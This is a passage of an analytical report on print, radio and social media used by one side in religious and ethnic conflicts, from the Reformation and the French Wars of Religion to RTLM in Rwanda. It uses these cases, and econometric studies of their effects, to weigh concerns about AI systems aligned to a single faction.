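# Printing, radio and social media in the service of one side: historical precedents for AI aligned to a faction

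## The question and how it can be tested

Persuasion technologies, such as print, radio, social media and chatbots, are means of reaching many people to change what they believe or do. Parties to religious, ethnic and national conflicts have used such technologies against their opponents for five centuries, and scholars still disagree about how much the technologies added to the violence. The best-known precedents are the presses of the German Reformation, which spread Martin Luther's attack on the Catholic Church after 1517; German radio under the Nazis; and Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private Rwandan station whose presenters called for the killing of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide.

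These cases are now cited in arguments about artificial intelligence. Much AI safety research concerns *alignment*, the effort to make an AI system do what people want. The familiar fear is that this effort will fail and the system will pursue something else. But even a system that obeys its controllers perfectly can make a conflict worse if they are one side in it.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an essay on an AI safety forum, considers a world in which many people each have an AI that carries out their intentions with superhuman skill. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; x-risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparable.) It argues that because people's intentions conflict, their AIs' actions will conflict too, and too fast for any existing human procedure to settle the disputes. The owners would also have reason to obstruct AI that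 answers to society as a whole, since they would lose power by it. One commenter objected that every human intention includes an unspoken condition, "and do so without disrupting social order", which a system that truly understood the intention would respect. The reply was that many people intend to disrupt social order. That seems right, since a militia leader who wants his neighbours gone, for example, has no such condition in mind.

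The essay makes its case without history, as do some other papers that share part of its concern. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods work equally well for any set of values, so whoever picks the values decides whether the result protects people or censors them. They name governments and the companies that train large models as the two parties able to make that choice. Their historical parallel is nuclear physics, which produced both energy and the bomb. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, asks what a system should be aligned to when human values conflict, but he expects much of the harm to come from interactions among systems and institutions, which can happen without a partisan owner.

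This report uses three terms to compare the historical cases with the AI case. *Capture* means that one party to a conflict gains control over the messages a persuasion technology carries. A *faithful instrument* is a technology that carries out the aims of whoever controls it without ever objecting. A printing press is one, because it will print a psalm or a call to murder. The people who operate such technologies may be less reliable, since a typesetter can refuse a job and a radio announcer can resign. An AI system is *aligned to one side* when it reliably pursues the aims of one party to a human conflict.

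In a passage that Monday Morning Memo reproduces, the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that Facebook's algorithms made consequential choices by themselves and so resembled newspaper editors more than printing presses. This is a good point, but an AI aligned to one side would still be a worry, because it could make choices as an editor does and yet, like a press, be unable to refuse what that side wanted.

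### Who has compared AI with the press and the radio

Most writers who cite these precedents are concerned with disruption, in which a new medium upsets the old order regardless of who controls it. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) credits printing with a part in the Reformation and suggests that language models may prove as transformative, for good or ill. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) counts the Reformation among the secondary effects of cheap print and infers that governments should watch the effects of AI more than the technology itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the press as a parallel for organised conflict about AI between "anti-AI radicals" and "AI-loyalists", who are people loyal to machines.

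In *After the Eighth Great Power*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, Oxford doctoral student Lisa Klaassen covers both the press and Nazi radio. She describes how the Nazi state seized the national broadcaster and subsidised cheap receivers so that a single voice reached millions of homes. With AI, she instead expects pervasive doubt, in which nobody trusts any evidence because anyone could have fabricated it. Stratechery's *Aggregator's AI Risk* describes nearly the opposite, calling AI "the anti-printing press" because AI collapses everything ever published into one answer. It argues that the resulting danger is largely commercial, since no single answer can please everyone and displeased customers leave.

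If AI does centralise, it matters who is at the centre, which The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* calls the open question. The article points out that print helped states standardise language and police writing, as well as helping Luther, and that millions died in the religious conflicts that followed. It accepts that someone could train a dominant AI to be hostile to liberal values, but argues that the training data make this hard. Zuckerman, in *AIxDemocracy*, has a similar concern about a few large companies but finds hope in the history of radio. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used radio for propaganda while Britain built a public broadcaster, so the technology did not determine its political use, and societies had about ten years to choose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the American newspapers that pushed for war with Spain in the 1890s to raise their sales,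 and warns that the few actors able to build advanced AI could use it to spread their preferred narratives.

The writers who come closest to discussing AI that takes a side treat it as the next propaganda tool. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) place generative AI in a line that runs from the pamphlet through the *Volksempfänger*, the "people's receiver" commissioned by propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. They define propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends, and they think AI changes its nature because a model can write a different message for each reader, while a newspaper is the same for everyone. *Authoritarian Recursions* (2025) makes much the same comparison with Nazi print, film and spectacle, and also stresses AI's greater scale and finer targeting. The partisan British site Left Foot Forward is blunter, directly comparing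 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to the Nazis' use of radio. The journalist Max Read, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, concludes more calmly that an AI people know to be under someone's control deserves the same suspicion as any newspaper or cable channel.

RTLM appears much less often. Foreign Policy's *How Africa's War on Disinformation Can Save Democracies Everywhere* (2024) recalls the 800,000 people killed in Rwanda in 1994 and asks how much worse the genocide would have been with deepfakes. The article treats AI as a source of forgeries for human propagandists, and its question assumes that radio had already made the genocide worse.

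The alarming versions of the comparison all need that assumption, which is easy to make without enough evidence. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, reports Harari's observation that *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual of 1486, far outsold Copernicus, as part of an argument that printing fed the witch hunts. But we can't tell from sales how many women would have burned had the book stayed in manuscript. The historian Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, accuses Harari of basing his alarm about AI on shallow scholarship, and the media scholar Jeff Jarvis said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that the danger lies in what people bring to a technology. Getting further requires specifying what effect a medium is supposed to have on a conflict and then finding a way to measure it.

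### Routes to violence, and away from it

The most obvious way a message can change behaviour is through a *persuasion effect*, in which it changes what the listener believes or wants. For example, a man who thought his neighbours were harmless comes to believe that they plan to kill him. The size of the effect depends on the audience's *predisposition*, which is what they already believed or felt about the target group. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a survey of AI persuasion, draws on older research in the psychology of persuasion to caution that people may seem persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour. A message can also *backfire*, moving its audience in the opposite direction from the one intended.

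A *coordination effect* changes behaviour because the listener learns what others will do, or what the authorities will permit. His opinion of the victims need not change. Suppose each of ten men in a village would join an attack only if he expected at least five of the others to come. Each doubts that enough of them will, so nobody attacks. Then a broadcast calls all loyal men to the crossroads at dawn. Each man hears it and knows that the others heard it too, so all ten turn up, though they hate the victims no more than they did the night before. A promise of impunity works in a similar way. If a station close to the government praises killers by name, a listener learns that the police will not arrest him for joining in.

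Klincewicz and colleagues, borrowing a scheme from the philosopher Adam Morton, separate the foot soldiers of an atrocity from the bureaucrats who authorise it and the ideologues who direct it. Propaganda gives the foot soldiers a rationale. The bureaucrats don't have to believe it, because they only need a plausible justification to cite.

Finally, a medium can tell killers where to go. Ramapo College quotes an RTLM broadcast that told people with guns to go at once to the "cockroaches", a slur for Tutsi, and "encircle them and kill them". If such a broadcast also names a person or a roadblock, it gives directions to people who are already armed.

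These routes are worth separating because a new technology may support one but not another. A chatbot is promising for persuasion because its conversations are private and tailored, but such conversations are poor for coordination because users don't know what anyone else heard.

Each of these routes can also reduce violence. Presenters can argue against hatred or announce that killers will face trial, and a man who learns that his neighbours are staying at home may do the same. A broadcast threat also reaches its targets, so a list of names that guides a militia may give a family time to flee. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* describes comparable uses for AI, such as scanning social media and satellite images for early signs of violence or producing factual replies to false rumours. A medium's net effect therefore has to be established from evidence, and it can differ between *onset*,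 when violence begins in a given place, and *participation*, how many people there take part.

### Two villages and a hill

The fact that the killing in Rwanda followed the broadcasts is weak evidence that the broadcasts caused it. *Debate continues about the media's role in driving Rwanda's genocide*, published in The Conversation, reports that the ruling party's youth wing founded the Interahamwe, the militia that led attacks on Tutsi civilians, and that hardliners from the same party launched the radio station RTLM. Because one faction built both, the station and the militia would have appeared together even if nobody had listened. The station's ideas were also already circulating in *Kangura*, an extremist magazine that had existed since 1990. Comparing listeners with non-listeners is no better, because people who already hold hateful views are more likely to tune in.

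Ideally, researchers would compare places that differ only in radio reception. In a *signal-strength design*, they try to do this by comparing similar places whose reception differs because of terrain and the location of transmitters. Economists have applied this design to both German radio and RTLM.

Two invented villages, East and West, each have 1,000 adults. They are the same distance from a transmitter and have similar soil, incomes and ethnic make-up, but a hill stands between the transmitter and West.

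1. From the transmitter's position and power and a map of the terrain, calculate the signal each village should receive. East gets a clear one and West gets none. The calculation uses no data on who actually listened, which would bring the haters' choice of station back in.
2. Count participation from a source that does not depend on reception, such as court records. Say 30 people in East took part in killings and 20 in West.
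3. Subtract. Reception went with 10 extra participants per 1,000 adults.
4. Repeat over hundreds of villages, adjusting for whatever else is known about them.

The last step usually takes the form of a regression,

$$V_i = \alpha + \beta R_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $V_i$ is participation in village $i$, $R_i$ is its predicted reception, $X_i$ stands for its known characteristics (distance to the transmitter, altitude, population) and $\varepsilon_i$ for everything else that affects violence. The number of interest is $\beta$, here 10.

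It measures the effect of radio only if, among villages alike in $X_i$, reception is unrelated to $\varepsilon_i$. This means the hill must affect violence only through the radio signal. If the hill also blocks the road, so that a lorry of militiamen reaches East in one hour and West in three, East will see more killing even with every radio switched off. Researchers cannot prove the assumption, but they can look for evidence against it, for instance by checking whether the villages with good reception were already more violent, or voted differently, before the station went on air.

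One can use $\beta$ to calculate the *attributable share*, the fraction of the violence that, by the study's estimate, would not have happened without the technology. In East it is 10 out of 30, or a third. For the whole country it is smaller. If 40% of villages resemble East and the rest resemble West, average participation is 24 per 1,000, and radio accounts for 4 of those 24, or about 17%.

*Spillover*, an effect of the broadcast on places that did not receive it, can change this answer a great deal. If 5 of West's 20 participants joined because men from East walked over the hill and recruited them, each village would have had 15 participants without radio. The national share would then rise from 17% to 37.5%, even though the observed numbers are the same. Spillover can also make an estimate too high if West's killers cross into East to kill and the researcher counts violence where it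 happens.

The design also cannot detect effects that are the same in both villages. If a broadcast emboldens ministers in the capital, for example, killing may rise equally in both, and the subtraction removes that increase. Nor can $\beta$ show whether the radio convinced people to kill or merely told them when to assemble.

### The famous cases are the bad ones

Even a perfect estimate for Rwanda would not show how often mass killing follows when partisans capture a media outlet, because people remember RTLM and Goebbels's radio for the killing that followed. Suppose that partisans captured 100 outlets in the past century and that mass killing followed in 3 cases. A historian who studies only those 3 cases will find a captured outlet in each and may well conclude that capture and mass killing go together, but will miss the 97 captured outlets that no mass killing followed. These figures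 are made up, but people do select precedents this way. Nobody cites the newspapers of the early United States as a precedent for genocide, although Zuckerman describes them as so partisan that political parties grew out of them.

The signal-strength design does not correct for this selection problem, because it compares villages within a country that researchers chose because a catastrophe happened there. Any effect RTLM had in Rwanda came during a war, with a militia in the field and a government that wanted the killing done. The same broadcasts might have added very little violence in a country whose police would have arrested the first attackers. Estimates from the worst cases measure how much a captured medium can contribute when the other conditions are present, but not how often those conditions are present. Learning that requires cases where both sides had presses, where hostile radio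 crossed a border into a different political setting, or where broadcasters tried to calm people down.

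## Printing in the German Reformation, 1517 to 1525

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated ninety-five theses against indulgences, certificates the Catholic Church sold to remit punishment for sin. Printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon issued the theses, and the Reformation became the first mass movement to use the press. Luther had written thirty works by 1520, and *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) cites an earlier historian's figure of more than 300,000 copies sold.

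### Why the printers served Luther

Luther's supporters never captured the presses and did not need to. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) describes printing as a for-profit trade, outside the guilds and with little censorship, which anyone with enough money could enter. A full set of equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, so owners had a strong reason to keep it in use.

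For decades the Church had been one of the printers' best customers, ordering service books, indulgences, and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. When attacks on indulgences began to sell, printers produced those too. Johann Schott of Strasbourg successfully published Luther's *Babylonian Captivity* in 1520 and a few weeks later printed the pope's condemnation of him. Johann Grüninger, also of Strasbourg, was a committed Catholic, but his firm produced Protestant works. Most printers would "cheerfully print for both sides", a phrase Dittmar and Seabold quote from the historian Andrew Pettegree. The main exceptions were firms that had official work to lose. City councils, which at first opposed Luther, usually gave their official printing to a single firm, and the firms known to have held these contracts were not early advocates of reform.

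The typical pamphlet was about eight pages long, cheap, easy to hide and written in German. A single copy would reach a new town, where a local printer set the text again, since there was no copyright to stop him. Printers rarely shipped pamphlets far in bulk, because carting paper was expensive and water ruined it. Luther's side therefore needed no distribution network, and each printer paid for his own edition because he expected to sell it.

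Few people could read these pamphlets. Literacy was probably no higher than 30% even in the most sophisticated towns, and 5% to 10% may have been more usual. But those who could read did so aloud in inns, workshops and marketplaces, and Luther wrote with listeners in mind, addressing one pamphlet to "all who read or hear this little book". People who couldn't read could also understand woodcuts that showed the pope as monstrous or greedy.

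Luther's Catholic opponents wrote much of their propaganda in Latin, which most people in an inn would not have understood if it were read aloud. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) adds that these opponents had no consistent message before the Council of Trent, which opened in 1545, and that they relied on local rulers to suppress heresy by force. Print did not inherently favour Protestants, and the failure was specific to the Catholic campaign in Germany, since Catholic writers in France later used the vernacular press to great effect.

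Suppression by force was also unreliable. The Reichstag, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, banned Luther's works in 1521. But the Empire was a loose federation of electors, princes, prelates and 65 imperial cities, and local authorities held much of the power (Rubin 2011, an early draft of *Printing and Protestants*). Luther's prince protected him, and printers in cities that enforced the ban lost sales to printers in cities that did not.

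### Measuring the effect of a press

Historians have argued for centuries about whether the Reformation would have succeeded without print. Rubin, an economist, tried to settle part of the question by comparing cities that had a printing press by 1500 with those that did not.

Of 756 cities in central and western Europe, 178 had a press by 1500. Rubin found that these cities were 11 percentage points more likely than the others to be Protestant by 1600, after adjusting for location and for characteristics such as size and whether they had a university or a bishop. The unadjusted shares, 30% of cities with a press and 35% of those without, are misleading because printers had settled in large cities, university towns and the seats of bishops, where they found customers, and bishops' cities were especially likely to stay Catholic.

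That adjustment covers only what he could measure, and he had no data on how many people in each city could read before printing arrived. Many of those who could were clergy, so literate cities may have attracted presses and also resisted reform, which would hide some of the effect of printing. He therefore used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg began printing around 1450, as an *instrument*, something that affects whether a city has a press but has no other influence on its religion. The early printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and they kept the recipe for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz roughly in circles. Distance serves the same purpose here as hills do in studies of signal strength.

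The calculation has two steps:

$$\text{Press}_i = a + b\,\text{Distance}_i + cX_i + u_i$$

$$\Pr(\text{Protestant}_i) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta\,\widehat{\text{Press}}_i + \gamma X_i)$$

The first equation uses city $i$'s distance to Mainz and its other characteristics, $X_i$, to predict whether it had a press. These characteristics include its distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the base of the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli. The second equation uses the predicted value, $\widehat{\text{Press}}_i$, in place of the actual one. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The second step has to leave out regions where every city made the same choice, such as Spain or England, so the estimates use between 200 and 361 cities.

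By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600. Rubin thinks the effect faded because more cities acquired presses, politics mattered more and the Catholic Church recovered some ground.

The paper changed a good deal between drafts, so readers may find quite different numbers under the same title. Rubin's working paper of June 2011 has the largest figure, 57.4 percentage points, but it counts any city within 10 miles of a press and covers only the Holy Roman Empire. The published article, Rubin (2014), gives the effect by 1600 as "at minimum 29 percentage points".

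| Version | Area | Access to print by 1500 | Protestant by | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, January 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | Press in the city | 1560 | 19 |
| Rubin, June 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | Press within 10 miles | 1600 | 57.4 |
| Rubin, 2012 | Central and western Europe | Press in the city | 1530 / 1560 / 1600 | 52.1 / 43.6 / 28.7 |
| Rubin, 2014 | 352 cities, by Becker and colleagues' count | Press in the city | 1600 | At least 29 |

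The published figure is preferable, but it is less certain than it appears. In the 2012 manuscript, the margin of error around the estimate for 1600 runs from about 1 point to about 56. According to a footnote, another standard method gives a slightly negative effect for that year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for 1530 and 1560 are more robust.

Distance from Mainz may also have influenced religion in ways other than through printing. Mainz lies on the Rhine, and merchants carried opinions as well as books. Rubin checked whether distance from Mainz predicts which cities had bishops, self-government, access to water or faster growth, and found that it does not. Jeremiah Dittmar, using different data, had found that cities closer to Mainz did grow differently in the sixteenth century. I think early printing probably helped bring the Reformation to many cities, but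 its effect on which cities were still Protestant in 1600 could be large or close to zero.

### What competition added

Whether a city had a press is a crude measure, since a city with one cautious printer counts the same as a city with six eager for business. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold asked whether competition between printers mattered. About 40% of European cities with printing had only one firm, and where there were several, they often formed cartels.

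Printers might have competed more in lively cities, where people would have welcomed Luther anyway. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the deaths of working printers between 1508 and 1517 as an instrument for competition. A master printer's death was a matter of chance, but it weakened his firm, broke up agreements with rivals and let newcomers in. All this happened before anyone outside Wittenberg had heard of Luther, so demand for his writings cannot explain the added competition.

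The researchers then needed to know which works were Protestant. Most religious authors have no recorded allegiance, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the titles of works by 459 authors whose religion was known. Titles at the time were long enough to summarise a work's argument. The model classified 86% of the known authors correctly.

Across 191 German-speaking cities, each additional printing firm before the Reformation made a city 13 to 18 percentage points more likely to produce at least 10, 25 or 50 Protestant publications, depending on the threshold. By the same method, competition also raised the chance of producing at least 10 Catholic publications by 22 points, and at least 25 by 24 points. Simpler comparisons that do not use printers' deaths show a clear effect only for Protestant works. Dittmar and Seabold accept that they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect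 on both. Competition may therefore have increased religious printing in general, with Luther's side gaining more because it had more works to sell.

I am cautious about the number of firms because it covers the whole decade before 1517. A newcomer who replaced a dead printer adds one to the count, even if the city never had more printers at any one time.

*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) also examines whether cities passed a Reformation law, which changed church services and often set up schools and poor relief. A city that printed one standard deviation more Protestant works in 1518 to 1521 was 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. This is a correlation, but Dittmar and Seabold report that the evidence from printers' deaths confirms it. In a summary for the LSE, they add a likely reason for the effect of competition. Book prices fell by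 25% when another firm entered a city, and printers under that pressure looked for something different to sell.

### Preachers, students and princes

Many historians doubt that print deserves so much credit. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose history of the book makes large claims for printing in general, called the idea that printing produced the Reformation "ridiculous". The social historian Robert Scribner emphasised talk, because most Germans met the new ideas by hearing them. He thought that the movement had no mass support at the start, and that historians therefore need to explain the work of its leaders and militants.

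The local histories support this objection. The Reformation usually took hold in a city through a small group of educated priests who already had a pulpit. Students also helped spread it. Becker and colleagues describe a study of 457 cities by Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff, which found that cities were much more likely to reform if they had sent more students to Wittenberg or Basel between 1517 and 1522. Ties to the Catholic universities of Cologne and Louvain lowered the odds of reform by 41%. Princes also influenced each other. In Davide Cantoni's data, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of neighbouring princes who had turned Protestant made a prince 17 percentage points more likely to follow.

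But preaching and print are competing explanations only if the preachers would have preached the same thing without the pamphlets. Dittmar and Seabold describe a common sequence in which print first reached the clergy and educated laymen, who passed the ideas on by word of mouth. Conversions made this way belong in Rubin's estimate, because a preacher with no press nearby would have had less to work from. Preaching could also supply material for print. In Zürich, a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in Zwingli's presence, and the city arrested them. Zwingli defended them in a sermon, which then circulated as a pamphlet.

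Earlier heresies help test how much the Reformation depended on printing. Jan Hus, a Prague preacher whom the Church burned in 1415, made many of Luther's complaints, and his followers set up rival churches across Bohemia without a printing press. Preaching could therefore spread a reformation through a region. But the Hussite movement spread no further, which defenders of the printing thesis emphasize. They have a point, though Luther also had a friendlier prince and an emperor distracted by Ottoman armies.

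Some of this influence was probably persuasion and some coordination, but the city data cannot be used to separate the two. A prince who converted after his neighbours did may have done so because he thought the emperor was now less likely to punish him, rather than because his religious beliefs had changed.

### The Twelve Articles

Rubin measured whether a city became Protestant, and Dittmar and Seabold measured what printers produced and whether councils changed the law. None of their estimates, including the 29 percentage points, measures how much print contributed to violence. Conversion often led to the seizure or destruction of Church property, and religious wars followed later, but a city could also convert by a vote and open a school.

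The German Peasants' War is the main case of violence in these years. The historian Lyndal Roper calls it the greatest popular uprising in western Europe before the French Revolution in *How the German Peasants’ War Exposed 16th-Century Europe’s Fragile Foundations*, an excerpt from her 2025 book *Summer of Fire and Blood*. The war began in 1524, when the peasants of one or two lords and abbots in the south-west stopped work and gathered in bands. At its height, well over 100,000 people took part.

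Luther's pamphlets helped lead to the Peasants' War, which Roper considers unthinkable without his ideas. In 1520 he published *The Freedom of a Christian*, and the German edition had the word "freedom" on its cover. His supporters later said that he meant spiritual freedom. But many peasants in the south-west were serfs, often of the monasteries he was attacking, and to them freedom also meant an end to serfdom. His refusal to recant before the emperor in 1521 also gave them an example of defiance.

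By early 1525 bands of peasants had spent weeks drawing up complaints against particular lords. In the town of Memmingen, Sebastian Lotzer, a furrier influenced by Luther and the local preacher Christoph Schappeler, probably worked hundreds of these complaints into the Twelve Articles. The Articles called for an end to serfdom and for access to woods and water that lords had claimed, and they cited the Bible for each demand. Printers published them, and they spread all over Germany.

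Historians commonly cite about 25 editions and 25,000 copies within two months. The number of copies seems to come from assuming 1,000 per edition, not from a count. Dittmar and Seabold collected data on nearly 300,000 editions from before 1600 but found print-run records for only several hundred.

The printed Articles cannot explain the onset of the revolt in the south-west, because peasants had already taken up arms and written down their grievances before Lotzer's text existed. Roper insists that this was "not a revolt driven by the literate few". The peasants had applied the new theology to their own lives before Lotzer did.

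The Articles could still have helped the revolt spread to places such as Franconia and Thuringia, where it arrived later. They allowed a village that had a quarrel with its abbot to join a cause shared by peasants hundreds of miles away. Rebels acknowledged the Articles even when they did not know exactly what was in them, and many areas rewrote them to suit local conditions. The Articles therefore seem to have coordinated rebels more than they persuaded them, because people who had not read them could not have been convinced by their arguments but could learn from their existence that others were rising. Rumours and messengers could also have spread that news. A proper test would compare similar villages that the printed Articles reached early and late, and narrative history cannot replace that comparison.

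For most of the Peasants' War, the rebels humiliated their lords but did not kill them. Then, from about May 1525, the lords' armies killed between 70,000 and 100,000 peasants, perhaps 1% of the population of the affected area, in little more than two months. Those armies had commanders and pay, and did not need pamphlets to direct them. If print contributed to the deaths, it did so mainly by helping to raise a revolt that the lords then crushed, so most of the victims came from the pamphlets' own audience. Any estimate of print's share of the deaths would have to cover both steps, from print to revolt and from revolt to massacre, and nobody can calculate that share from the surviving evidence.

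Luther, meanwhile, had first urged both sides to settle, but in May he turned on the rebels in *Against the Murderous, Thieving Hordes of Peasants*, telling the princes to strike them down like mad dogs. The tract gave rulers a religious justification from the most famous critic of the old order. It probably did not change the outcome, since the rebels were already losing by May and the princes had their own reasons to fight.

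Within eight years, the same trade had printed indulgences for the Church, Luther's attacks on them, the peasants' demands and Luther's call to kill the peasants. Each press printed for whoever was paying at the time. The trade as a whole served no single side, because hundreds of separate owners made their own decisions and Luther could not stop them. The German state could later stop opponents from using radio because it controlled the transmitters. Luther also could not control how people interpreted his message. Readers in Swabia decided for themselves what "freedom" meant, and no later pamphlet could undo that.

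This openness gave weaker groups a voice, which is an advantage over a captured medium, but it did not protect them. The peasants could get their case into print within weeks, but printing could not give them military strength.

### A manual for magistrates

Print could also spread killing when no warring party was using it. The dates and places of witch trials are a better test of the influence of *The Hammer of Witches* (*Malleus maleficarum*), a witch-hunting manual, than the sales Harari cited. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. People had believed in witches for centuries before that without hunting them on anything like this scale.

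Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, first had the *Malleus Maleficarum* printed in Speyer in 1487. It recast the village sorceress as a member of a satanic conspiracy against Christian society, a theory that a few theologians had already set out in manuscript. Kramer's larger innovation was to tell judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict a witch. He defended torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which courts did not ordinarily allow. He aimed the book at princes and their law courts, partly because Church authorities had obstructed his own campaigns.

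In 2024 three sociologists published a study of 553 cities in Central Europe between 1400 and 1679. They recorded when and where cities held witch trials and printers issued witch-hunting manuals. They also measured rival explanations for the trials: weak government, competition between churches, each city's position in the trade network, and bad weather, which might have led people to look for scapegoats. If the manuals helped cause trials, trials should follow their publication. If cities also learned from one another, a city should be more likely to start trials after its neighbours had.

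The data support both expectations. Cities took up witch-hunting after the manuals appeared, and trials nearby made a city more likely to begin its own. The researchers conclude that the two influences worked together. A magistrate could learn from the book why witches were dangerous and how to convict them, and then see that respectable authorities in a neighbouring town were holding trials. In this report's terms, the book's influence is a persuasion effect on officials, and the neighbouring town's is largely a coordination effect.

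I find the neighbour effect easier to believe than a large independent effect of the book. Printers followed demand, so a growing appetite for trials could have led to new manuals, just as new manuals could have led to trials. Kramer's book went through fourteen editions by 1520 and fifteen more between 1574 and 1620, with none in the half-century between. The worst hunts came around the time of the second wave of editions, amid religious conflict and failed harvests. If the book alone had been enough to cause them, they should have come soon after the first. The manuals seem to have given frightened officials a theory and a procedure, which they used when other conditions pushed them to.

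Protestant and Catholic courts both adopted Kramer's message about witches, so it did not belong to one side in a war. Its victims were scattered individuals with no party or army to answer for them. Towns also influenced their neighbours, so a town with no press might have started burning witches because people in a nearby town had read Kramer.

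## Print on both sides in the French Wars of Religion

By the time civil war broke out in France in 1562, Catholics and Protestants each had their own presses and had printed a great deal of abuse against each other. In Germany, by contrast, Luther's Catholic opponents had largely left the popular pamphlet to him. France is therefore a good early case for asking whether a rival press restrains a partisan one or makes the quarrel worse.

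### From the placards to the Edict of Nantes

On the night of 17 October 1534, opponents of the Catholic Mass put up printed posters, known as placards, in Paris and several other towns, and even on the door of the king's bedchamber, at Amboise by most accounts. A pastor named Antoine Marcourt had arranged their printing in Neuchâtel, Switzerland. According to Musée protestant's *The posters incident (1534)*, the text likened the Mass to witchcraft and accused the pope, bishops, priests and monks of lying. François I had been fairly tolerant of reformers until then, but the posters turned him to repression.

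Repression then helped give French Protestants a press abroad. In 1544 the theology faculty of Paris, the Sorbonne, published a list of banned books. Racaut (1999) reports in *Hatred in Print* that the list had no effect until the next year, when the Parlement of Paris, a powerful royal law court, began to enforce it. Several Protestant printers fled with their skills and money to Geneva, where John Calvin led the Reformed church. From 1551 nobody could legally print a religious book in France without the approval of both the Sorbonne and the Parlement, so Genevan books circulated underground. Businessmen took the division less seriously. Some Catholic printers kept dealing with Protestant centres after the wars began, and from 1573 Geneva let its own printers produce Catholic works.

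From 1555 French converts, later known as Huguenots, left the Catholic Church for illegal Reformed congregations. Henri II, who had persecuted them, died in 1559 after a jousting accident, and the crown passed to his young sons. In the failed Conspiracy of Amboise of March 1560, armed conspirators tried to separate François II from his chief advisers, the Duke of Guise and his brother, the Cardinal of Lorraine. François died that December. His mother, Catherine de Medici, governed on behalf of his brother Charles IX and tried conciliation. An edict of January 1562 gave the Huguenots freedom of worship, but the first of eight civil wars began within months.

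The worst massacre came during a nominal peace. In August 1572 Huguenot nobles gathered in Paris for the wedding of the Protestant prince Henri of Navarre to the king's sister. On 24 August, St Bartholomew's Day, Catholics killed the Huguenot leaders and then attacked ordinary Protestants in Paris and later in other cities. Mark's *St. Bartholomew's Day Massacre* puts the death toll at 5,000 to 25,000.

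Benedict (2016) explains in *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?* that until 1584 the main issue was how freely Huguenots could worship. That year Henri of Navarre, a Protestant, became heir to the throne, and the main issue became whether a Protestant could be king. Militant Catholics formed the Catholic League to stop him. He nevertheless became Henri IV, converted to Catholicism in 1593, and in 1598 issued the Edict of Nantes, which allowed both religions to exist in France.

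### Orgies and plots

Racaut argues that historians wrongly expected France to follow the German pattern. French Catholic authors matched and often exceeded the Protestants' output throughout the wars, writing in French with the support of the Paris printing industry. Racaut read about a hundred titles, mostly Catholic and mostly from 1557 to 1572, and found Catholic printing split about equally between defences of doctrine and attacks on the Protestants' character. The attacks portrayed Huguenots as disgusting, which even listeners who couldn't follow an argument about the Eucharist could understand. Racaut thinks these attacks helped to keep the majority Catholic.

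The best-documented accusation dates from 4 September 1557, when students discovered three or four hundred Protestants holding a secret communion service in a house on the rue St Jacques, near the Sorbonne. The French army had just lost a battle at St Quentin, Paris feared attack, and a furious crowd gathered. People beat the arrested women and called them whores because of a rumour that the worshippers had come for an orgy. The next year Antoine de Mouchy, a senior Sorbonne theologian whom the king had put in charge of hunting heretics, repeated the rumour in print.

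Pagans had told the same story about the first Christians, including the detail that someone put out the lamp as a signal to begin. Christian writers then told it about one heretical sect after another, and in the fuller versions the worshippers also killed and ate babies. De Mouchy argued that because earlier heretics had met in secret and been lechers, the Huguenots, who also met in secret, must be lechers too. Other writers compared the Huguenots to the Albigensians, heretics in southern France whom the Church had crushed by crusade in the thirteenth century, implying that the king should crush the Huguenots too.

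Jean de la Vacquerie added a charge of treason. He claimed that the worshippers in the rue St Jacques had been conspiring against the crown while an enemy army was in Picardy, and that they had agreed to burn down the Sorbonne's library. Such accusations were much harder to dismiss after the Conspiracy of Amboise, because some Protestants really had plotted.

At least some people believed the stories about orgies. The Cardinal of Lorraine brought two apprentices before Catherine de Medici to testify about what they said they had seen at a Protestant meeting. She believed them until women of her household persuaded her to have the apprentices questioned again, and their story collapsed. In 1562 a city councillor from Troyes, in trouble for attending a Protestant service, told the judges that he had gone only in the hope of an orgy and had been disappointed, and they laughed and let him off.

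### Martyrs and atrocities

The Protestants recognised where the story came from. An anonymous *Apologie* followed the early Christian writer Tertullian, who had answered the same charge when pagans made it against the first Christians. The parallel implied that the Protestants, as the lie's new victims, were the true heirs of the martyrs. In 1559 the Protestant Nicolas des Gallars even brought up the charge of killing babies, which de Mouchy had left out, because it completed the parallel. Antoine de la Roche Chandieu, who published a history of the persecutions in Paris in 1563, wrote that the *Apologie* had rid many people of their bad opinion of Protestant meetings, though he was not a neutral judge.

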